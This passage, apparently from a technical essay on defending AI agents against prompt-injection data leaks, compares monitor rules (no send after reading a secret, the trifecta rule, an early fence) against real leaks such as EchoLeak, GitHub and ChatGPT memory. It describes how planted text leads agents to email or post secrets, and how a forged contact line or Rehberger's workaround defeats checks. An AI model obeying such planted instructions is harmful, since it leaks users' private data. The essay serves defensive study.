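An agent that needs all three must start a new session with an empty context or work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Meta offers this as a rule to follow until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

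Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, prefers the Rule of Two to the trifecta in one respect, because "changes state" also covers damage other than theft, such as a planted instruction to delete files. He also explains why neither rule relies on detecting planted text. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences, adjusting their attacks as they went. They beat most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time, and human contestants beat all 12.

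Meta's example is an email assistant much like Dana's. The developer can let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep private data away from it, or restrict it to trusted recipients and approved drafts. The developer makes these choices before the assistant runs, but Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. It can start with web access and no private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate when it opens internal systems. This describes Schneider's automaton, so "no send after reading a secret" is one way to comply with the Rule of Two.

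Meta describes the goal as breaking the chain from [A] to [B] to [C]. A developer who read this as a fixed order of events would leave open the gap shown in the table above. Limiting each session to two of the three properties avoids that gap.

Some designs check combinations of tools before a session begins, without considering untrusted content. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) gave 32 tools a total of 16 security policies and tested which policies could appear together. Its default mode rejected 79.2 per cent of pairs, and a looser mode rejected 42.5 per cent. These are shares of possible pairs, so they don't show how many real tasks would fail, but they suggest that banning combinations in advance is too broad a restriction.

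### FORGE and runs with several branches

Palumbo and colleagues wrote a version of the trifecta rule for FORGE, their monitor for agents:

`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

FORGE blocks an action if it is an external send, untrusted content may have influenced it, and it may carry a secret. This rule and the rules that define its terms are written in Datalog, a database query language. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. Similarly, an event is marked HasSecret if it is sensitive input or depends on an event marked HasSecret. One event depends on another if the other may have influenced it, directly or through a chain of events.

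This matters when a run has branches. Suppose Dana asks for a salary report and an email confirming a meeting with a supplier. The main agent immediately gives each job to a separate helper agent with its own context.

| Event | Depends on | Tainted | Has a secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dana makes the two requests | nothing | no | no |
| 2. Helper A reads the inbox, including an outsider's email | 1 | yes | no |
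| 3. Helper A reads the salary file | 1, 2 | yes | yes |
| 4. Helper B tries to email the supplier | 1 | no | no |
| 5. Helper A tries to email the outsider | 1, 2, 3 | yes | yes |

A trifecta rule applied to the whole session blocks both emails, because by event 4 the session has read both a secret and untrusted content. FORGE's rule blocks only the email at event 5. It allows the confirmation to the supplier, which is safe because nothing helper A read could have reached helper B.

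If helper A had reported back before the main agent wrote helper B's instructions, event 4 would depend on events 2 and 3, and FORGE would refuse it too. To refuse it when helper A instead saves the figures in a file that helper B opens, FORGE has to record that link. Palumbo and colleagues point out that an unnecessary link only causes extra refusals, while a missing one prevents the rule from detecting the dependency.

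Most assistants in the published leaks had a single context, where FORGE's rule has no advantage over the trifecta rule. Nobody can tell which parts of the context influenced an answer, so FORGE treats each model output as dependent on every earlier message. Its rule then covers the whole session, as the trifecta rule does.

Palumbo and colleagues tested the rule on an agent with GPT-4.1-mini, which had to summarise a document containing instructions to email secret merger plans to an outsider. The agent sent the plans in all five runs when it had only a written warning against leaks, and in none with FORGE, although it tried six times. With FORGE, it also completed a harmless task in all five runs, but that task involved emailing a colleague, which the original order rule would also have allowed. The test therefore confirms that FORGE blocks the leak, but it doesn't show that the condition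 on untrusted content allows any harmless work that the original rule would have blocked.

### A fence at the first untrusted read

The third rule ignores secrets:

G(send → ¬O untrusted)

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves that prompt injection adds no leaks under a rule of this kind, which it calls a fence. When the agent first reads untrusted content, a monitor permanently revokes every tool that planted text could get the model to call.

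To define "adds", Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys planted text. The real agent is secure if all of its leaks also occur in the reference agent. For example, a user might authorise an assistant to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. Planted text that gets the calendar sent reveals nothing that a genuine request wouldn't. A password reset code sent because of planted text would be an added leak.

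Before the first untrusted read, the context contains no planted text for the model to follow. After it, the monitor refuses every call that planted text triggers, and the attacker can't detect the refusals. The attacker therefore receives only what the plan would have sent anyway. The proof checker Isabelle verified the full proof of this.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- A trusted planner fixes the list of steps before the agent reads anything untrusted, and ordinary software carries them out.
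- Each injection produces a single tool call, at a moment that doesn't depend on the secret.
- The monitor checks every tool call and every untrusted read.
- Displaying an answer has no effect that the attacker can see, such as loading an image.

The first assumption, a fixed plan, excludes most of the agents in the published leaks, because their models chose each step as they went along. A developer could still enforce a fence on such an agent, and if the monitor blocked every possible route out, nothing could leak afterwards. The theorem adds a guarantee for agents that keep some tools after the fence closes, but only if their plan is fixed.

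The fence also depends on limiting each injection to one call. Dongol describes a plan that reads an email and sends its text back to the sender. If planted text can run a small program instead of making one call, it can replace the stored email text with a secret. The plan then sends the secret, and the fence doesn't stop it because the plan needs the send tool.

Dongol also excludes tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker, and lists tool poisoning as out of scope. However, an appendix models Invariant Labs' calculator by treating the tool's description as untrusted content that the agent reads first, so the fence closes at the start of the session. Revoking only the malicious server's tools would not be enough, because the calculator's description could still redirect an email through a trusted server.

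#### Late, middle and early fences

Dongol uses three examples to show where in a plan sending has to be disabled. In each, the plan itself disables sending by calling a lock.

| Fence | Order of steps | What planted text can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Read the email, read the secret, lock | The secret, between the second step and the lock |
| Middle | Read the email, lock, read the secret | Data already in the agent's memory, before the lock |
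| Early | Lock, read the email, read the secret | Nothing |

"No send after reading a secret" avoids the late fence's gap because its ban begins automatically when the agent reads a secret. Like the middle fence, though, it leaves a gap between the outsider's email and the first labelled secret, when the agent can still send out whatever an earlier session left in its memory. The monitor can close this gap only by labelling the memory as secret. The trifecta rule has the same weakness.

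The main advantage of an early fence is that it works without labels on secrets. It would therefore protect the salary figures that Dana's colleagues quoted in an unlabelled email, or a security code in a subject line.

The disadvantage is that an assistant that has read one outsider's email can't send anything afterwards, even a reply. Palumbo and colleagues tested a similar policy from an earlier system, FIDES, which forbids consequential actions once the context contains untrusted content and also restricts where confidential data may go. They ran a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. The agent completed 83.7 per cent of the harmless tasks without a monitor, but only 33.2 per cent with the FIDES policy. It completed 62.5 per cent with another policy, which checked whether the user had requested an action and where the action's target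 came from. Both policies reduced successful attacks from 14.1 per cent to under 1 per cent. This is good evidence that an agent can safely do some things after reading untrusted content if the monitor examines each action more closely.

Dongol's standard of security doesn't account for this kind of loss. A monitor that refuses every call fully meets the standard, so developers have to measure completed tasks separately.

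#### Restoring the tools

An assistant that handles one request after another eventually needs its tools back. Dongol shows that restoring them when the user makes a new request leaks data. The old email is still in the context, so the model can follow its instructions as soon as sending works again. The monitor should wait for a new session to restore the tools, as with the ban in the original rule.

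The alternative is to ask the user, as Meta suggests for agents that need all three properties. The protection this gives depends on what the approval covers. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves a reply and the monitor then permits the next email, whatever it contains. Planted text gets the model to send private data first, which uses up the approval, and the monitor blocks the user's own reply. If the approval covers only the exact text, no other message can go out. An attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether the private data matches the approved reply, but that leak is tiny by comparison.

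#### Dongol's models of the GitHub and memory leaks

Dongol models the GitHub leak as a plan to read private data, read a public issue and display a summary. Without a fence, the agent follows instructions in the planted issue and opens a pull request containing the private data. If the monitor revokes the pull request tool when the agent reads the issue, the theorem applies and the data doesn't leak.

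The model simplifies the real case in important ways. A real fence would also have to revoke write access to public branches, since the agent wrote to one before opening the pull request. Dealing with an open issue may also require a pull request, which Dongol acknowledges the fence would block.

In the model of the ChatGPT memory leak, the monitor misses one source of untrusted content. It revokes image loading when ChatGPT opens a web page, but not when ChatGPT loads the user's saved memories. The planted instruction therefore returns in the second chat while images can still load.

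Dongol proposes treating the memory as untrusted content. Once ChatGPT loads it, ChatGPT can no longer load images or use the tool that saves memories, and a version of the theorem for endless runs applies. Taken literally, this would severely limit the memory feature, since ChatGPT could save nothing new in any chat that began by loading old memories.

A better rule might be to refuse to save memories once a chat contains untrusted content, and to trust the memory otherwise. Dongol's model can't assess this rule, because it doesn't connect what the agent saves to what it later loads. ChatGPT's refusal to save memories after browsing had the same aim, but it depended on the model, and Rehberger got around it. A monitor could enforce the rule reliably. It could also allow such memories but mark them as untrusted, just as it can mark notes as secret.

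### Five leaks under the three rules

The table tests one leak of each kind again.

| Leak | No send after reading a secret | Trifecta rule | Fence at the first untrusted read |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, text copied from a web page (2023) | Stopped only by the wide version | Not stopped, unless pasted text counts as untrusted | Not stopped, unless pasted text counts as untrusted |
| EchoLeak | Stopped only by the wide version, if a request to Microsoft's address counts as a send | Same verdict | Same verdict, even without labels on secrets |
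| GitHub's tool server | Stopped by the narrow version | Same verdict | Same verdict, even without labels on secrets |
| Claude Code name lookup | Stopped by the narrow version, if ping counts as a send | Same verdict, if the reviewed file also counts as untrusted | Same verdict, if the reviewed file also counts as untrusted |
| ChatGPT memory | Stopped only by the wide version | Not stopped, unless the memory counts as untrusted | Not stopped, unless the memory counts as untrusted |

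A rule that also watches for untrusted content would do worse on two of the leaks. In the 2023 ChatGPT leak, the user pasted the attacker's text into the chat without noticing, so a monitor would naturally classify it as the user's own words. In the memory leak, the attacker's text comes from the user's own account. The original rule stops both leaks without depending on who wrote the text, although it has to treat the user's messages as secret.

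The new condition doesn't help when the monitor can't recognise a send, as in EchoLeak and the name lookup. If the monitor counts requests to Microsoft's servers as internal, or ping as a harmless test, all three rules allow the leak. FORGE had this problem on AgentDojo too. Excluding attacks whose tool calls FORGE had blocked, the few remaining successes were in the agent's final answer, which FORGE didn't check. It would miss an image address in a chat answer for the same reason.

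The trifecta rule allows more harmless work in several of these products. Copilot could display outside images after retrieving a secret document, as long as it had retrieved nothing from outside the company. A coding agent could read a private library and then open a pull request on a public project, as long as it had not read any issues or comments from strangers. The fence would also allow both. Unlike the fence, the trifecta rule would also let an agent read a stranger's issue and fix the bug in public, as long as the agent stayed out of private repositories.

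How much this helps depends on how often an agent works without reading outsiders' text. An assistant that summarises the inbox every morning reads some almost immediately, and so does a coding agent that works on open-source software. For these agents, the trifecta rule soon blocks the same sends as the original rule.

The trifecta rule also does not protect against leaks that involve no planted text. If the model picks the wrong recipient for the salary figures, the trifecta rule allows an email that the original rule would block. Meta likewise warns that the Rule of Two does not sufficiently protect against an agent's own mistakes. A developer could reasonably keep the stricter rule for a few obvious secrets, such as SSH keys and tables of access tokens, and use the trifecta rule for everything else.

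## What ordinary work would the rule have blocked?

For each kind of leak, some legitimate tasks involve an agent reading the same data and then contacting an outsider. The rule "no send after reading a secret" blocks these tasks too, because it depends only on the order of events.

### Harmless tasks with the same order of events

| Product | Events in the leak | An ordinary task with the same order |
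|---|---|---|
| Mail assistant (Dana's case) | Reads the inbox, opens the salary file, emails an outsider | A job candidate asks what a post pays. The assistant reads the inbox, opens the salary file and emails the candidate the figure |
| Research assistant (ShadowLeak) | Reads the mailbox, opens a web page | The user asks what a new employee needs before starting. The agent reads the mailbox, learns that the employee needs a work permit, and opens the government's page on permits |
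| Coding agent (GitHub's tool server) | Reads a public issue, reads private repositories, writes to a public one | A stranger reports a crash in a public library. The agent reads the issue, checks how the developer's private app uses the library, and proposes a fix in public |
| Messaging agent (WhatsApp) | Lists the chats, messages an unknown number | A friend has sent the user a plumber's number. The agent finds it in the chats and messages the plumber |

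With the labels that stop each leak, the rule blocks the last step of all four tasks.

The assistant can't do the mail task under the rule, because the answer is in the secret file, so Dana has to write to the candidate without its help. The research task is also impossible as described, since the agent learns what to look up only by reading the mail. If the user already knows the question, the rule allows the agent to open the permit page first and read the mail afterwards. The rule also allows a report on the user's own documents alone, one of the uses in The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*. But it would often block a report that draws on both Gmail and the web, which Radware gives as an example of normal use.

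The other two tasks need only some extra effort. The developer can describe the crash and keep the agent out of the private app. The WhatsApp user can save the plumber's number as a contact, if the monitor treats contacts as insiders. The user has to do this personally, because an agent that could add contacts could also add the attacker.

The rule would block much more ordinary work if the whole inbox were labelled secret. Meta's example of a mail assistant is meant to summarise unread messages, read older ones for context, and send replies and follow-ups. After doing either of the first two jobs, it could no longer reply to outsiders.

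A finer label would save some of these replies. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe a rule called "permitted flow", in which each item's label lists the people who may read it. The agent may send data only if every recipient is on the list. Data that comes from two items, x and y, gets the readers they have in common:

R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

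Dana's company and a supplier may both read that supplier's emails, so the assistant can open one and reply. If the assistant also opens a second supplier's email, only Dana's company may read both, so the assistant can no longer write to either supplier. It would have to open each message in a separate context instead of loading the whole inbox. The assistant still can't answer the job candidate, because the candidate isn't a permitted reader of the salary file.

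### How often similar rules flag harmless runs

Nobody seems to have measured how much ordinary work "no send after reading a secret" would block. The replay study by Kekatos and colleagues comes close, but it tested different rules. Its five general rules require approval before an agent deletes something, turns off a protection, moves money, exports data, or changes a device or setting, whether or not the agent has read a secret.

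The main test used recorded AgentDojo runs of an agent with GPT-4o and no defences. The rules fired on 70.1 per cent of 1,931 successful attacks and on 29.3 per cent of 123 harmless runs. The results varied greatly by type of task:

| AgentDojo tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Office | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Chat | 63.9% | 15.4% |
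| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

Each AgentDojo run has only one user message, at the start, so the recordings contain no approvals of actions the agent proposes. The rules therefore fired on every action of a listed type, and a list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts. Banking did worst because users ask the agent to move money, which is also what attackers want it to do.

The export rule still gives a rough upper limit for the order rule. On its own, it flagged 10.6 per cent of the harmless runs. Without approvals, it flagged every run that contained a call on its list of exports. The order rule would flag only the runs in which the agent read a secret before such a call, so with the same list it couldn't flag more than 10.6 per cent. But the list leaves out tools that fetch web pages, so a list long enough to stop ShadowLeak would probably flag more.

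This result is mildly encouraging for the rule, but it is weak evidence about any particular job. AgentDojo's tasks are not a sample of what people ask agents to do, and many involve no message to anyone. In a flagged run, the agent might also have found another way to finish the task if the action had been blocked. Kekatos and colleagues didn't rerun the agent with the block in place to check.

### Checking who receives the message

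Kekatos and colleagues also tried a more precise rule for email, which fires only if the recipient is unfamiliar:

G(send(r) → O known(r))

Here known(r) is true of an event when a tool result lists the address r in a contact field, such as sender or participant. An address in the body of an email doesn't count. On the office tasks, this check reduced the share of harmless runs flagged from 15.2 to 10.9 per cent, while the share of successful attacks detected fell only from 42.5 to 39.2 per cent.

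The check improved the result in two of 46 harmless runs. Across all the models in the collection, it cleared 37 of 1,376 harmless office runs, so the direction of the improvement is more certain than its size. A similar check on payees in banking cut the share of harmless runs flagged from 44 to 24 per cent, but detection fell from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent.

A developer could add the same check to the order rule:

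G(send(r) ∧ ¬O known(r) → ¬O read)

After reading a secret, the agent could then write only to addresses it had already found in a contact field. Dana's assistant could answer the job candidate, whose address appears as the sender of an email. But the attacker's address also appears as a sender if the attacker wants the figures sent to the account that the planted email came from. The AgentDojo attacks put the attacker's address in the message body, so the detection figures don't reflect this weakness.

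#### One planted line

Kekatos and colleagues found another way to defeat the check. They took the successful attacks it had flagged and added one line to each recording, naming the attacker's account or address in the format of a contact entry. The check then accepted the attacker in 94 per cent of 403 banking runs and 99 per cent of 203 office runs. A quoted or forwarded line worked equally well, but a mention in ordinary prose never worked. The line could defeat the check without fooling the model, because the check relied on text that an attacker could write.

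The repaired check accepted a value only if it came from the answer to a lookup the agent had made. A planted line may look like a tool result, but it doesn't answer any request. With this condition, none of the planted lines worked, and the check flagged the same numbers of attacks and harmless runs as before.

The repair is convincing for this attack, since it removes the cause and had no downside in the test. An attacker who can forge a lookup or control the tool that answers it could still get around the repair. It also probably wouldn't help when the attacker is the sender of an email, because the agent did ask for the inbox. Kekatos and colleagues suggest requiring contacts to predate the session, but the recordings lack the information to test this. That requirement would still admit a stranger who had written the week before, so the user's own address book is a safer source.

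#### A permitted recipient and forbidden data

Even a reliable list of recipients doesn't settle what each may receive. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an outside auditor a report with only the totals of some invoices. Planted text gets the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into the report. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file's name looks ordinary, so a check on the recipient would let the report through.

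Permitted flow would stop the report if the auditor weren't a permitted reader of the rows. It would also stop the totals, because data derived from the rows keeps the rows' label, so somebody would have to approve sending them.

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested a similar conflict with a coding agent that had to upload a status report to an approved service. With all network access blocked, the agent completed 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another. Allowing requests to the approved service restored the uploads, but it also let through secrets that planted text had led the agent to include. A filter that checked for lines copied from secret files missed two attacks in which the agent sent a password-like value without the rest of its line.

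In that experiment, the agent was allowed to read its settings file, so the order rule would have refused any upload after that, whether or not the upload contained the secret. A stricter check on content did better. A monitor that accepted only the expected report refused both attacks, but also two harmless reports with different formatting. A version that ignored formatting differences accepted the harmless reports and still refused the attacks. These last tests involved only 16 runs with one model, and the method needs a report whose contents someone can specify in advance, so it suits a nightly status upload but not Dana's correspondence.

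Data sent to a permitted recipient can also reach others. Slack's link preview, for example, carried data from a private channel to an outside server. In a second demonstration by Embrace The Red, the data came from another Slack channel, so an agent that only moves messages within Slack can leak them too. A list of permitted channels makes the rule less restrictive, but it is safe only with link previews turned off.

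### Asking the user to approve the send

The obvious exception is to let Dana approve the email to the job candidate. Dana can read the draft and knows that the candidate is real. Approval would allow all four ordinary tasks again, but it would also allow the leaks if the user approved without looking.

In Invariant Labs' GitHub demonstration, Claude Desktop asked for confirmation by default, but users could remove that protection by choosing "Always Allow". If a rule against sending after reading a secret came with the same option, one click would turn it off. In the WhatsApp case, even a user who checked each request could miss the leak, because the visible part of the message looked like just a greeting.

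Users often seem to approve permission prompts without reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of prompts, and that 62 per cent of users have bypassed the prompts or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands. Most of the approved commands were probably harmless, so the 97 per cent figure alone doesn't show that users were careless.

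An experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for an automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, the decline over a session suggests that approval works better when requests are rare.

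An order rule would help with that, because the agent would need approval only after it has read a secret. Kolluri and colleagues tested a related policy on AgentDojo. The policy lets an agent send data if it has read nothing untrusted or if every recipient may read the data, and it allows other consequential actions only if the agent has read nothing untrusted. With the model o3-mini, the policy required an average of 32.4 approvals across all completed tasks, compared with 48.2 when the user had to approve every consequential action.

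With GPT-5, an agent under this policy completed 43.4 per cent of tasks without any approvals, 66.2 per cent with at most one approval per task, and 72.3 per cent with no limit. Allowing one approval per task therefore recovered most of the lost work. The experiment assumed that the user approved every request in a completed task, so it measures convenience, not whether people would spot an attack.

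Agents can also plan their work to avoid needing approval. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent that was given the policy and planned when to read untrusted text. With GPT-5, it completed 72.7 per cent of tasks without any approvals. A research assistant given the order rule could similarly visit the web before opening the mailbox, whenever the task allowed.

#### What the question should show

A request to email a file to an auditor looks harmless unless the user knows what went into the file. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The volunteers saw one of four kinds of prompt:

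| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant earlier events linked to the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

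Participants clearly made fewer mistakes when the prompt gave them more information. It is less certain that linking the events works better than showing the plain log, because the study was small and its estimate is compatible with no difference. Real users would probably make more mistakes with any of these prompts, because far fewer than half of the requests they see are attacks and they have less reason to be suspicious.

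A monitor for the order rule already records the most useful fact to show the user, which is the secret the agent read before it tried to send. It could show Dana that the assistant opened the salary file and is now trying to email a particular address, along with the whole message. This text should come from the monitor's own record, because the model might describe the action in the attacker's words. The user still has to make the right choice, and about a quarter of unsafe requests got through even with the best prompt.

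The monitor also needs a reliable way to recognise an approval. In an early version of their test, Kekatos and colleagues treated any tool whose name contained "ack" as an acknowledgement. This included the tool for adding a user to Slack, so using it counted as approval and turned off the rules for the rest of the run. After they corrected this and a similar error, detection in the chat tasks rose from 40.3 to 63.9 per cent. A developer should instead have the approval button send a signal that the agent can't produce.

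Some exceptions to the rule are too dangerous to approve through a routine prompt. The check in Claude Code's automatic mode is now designed never to approve certain actions, including sending secrets to outsiders. A user who still wants such an action has to leave that mode or run the command personally. The check also looks up whether code is going to a public, private or trusted repository, so private code can still move between private projects. This is a good compromise for the coding agent, although the check relies on a model's judgement and can miss attacks.

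### Starting a fresh session

Meta allows an agent to regain an ability in a new session with an empty context. For the coding task, the developer could let the agent study the private app in one session, then start another and describe the library's bug in a sentence or two. The agent has read no secret in the second session, so the rule lets it open a public pull request.

Whether this is safe depends on what the second session receives. A new ChatGPT chat loads saved memories, which in the memory leak included the attacker's instructions.

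A handover note has the same problem. If the agent describes the bug in a note after reading the private app, the note may contain private code. If the note keeps its secret label, as saved notes should, the rule bars the second session from sending as soon as it opens the note. The developer has to write the note, or read it and remove the label, which is another form of approval.

GitLost is a useful test because its workflow already had a separate job to post the agent's comment. That job did not need to open the private repository, because the draft already contained the secret. Starting afresh would have prevented this leak only if the draft had been left behind or had kept its label, which would have stopped the job from posting it. Meta acknowledges that its rule is hard to apply to background agents like this one, because there may be nobody available to approve an exception.
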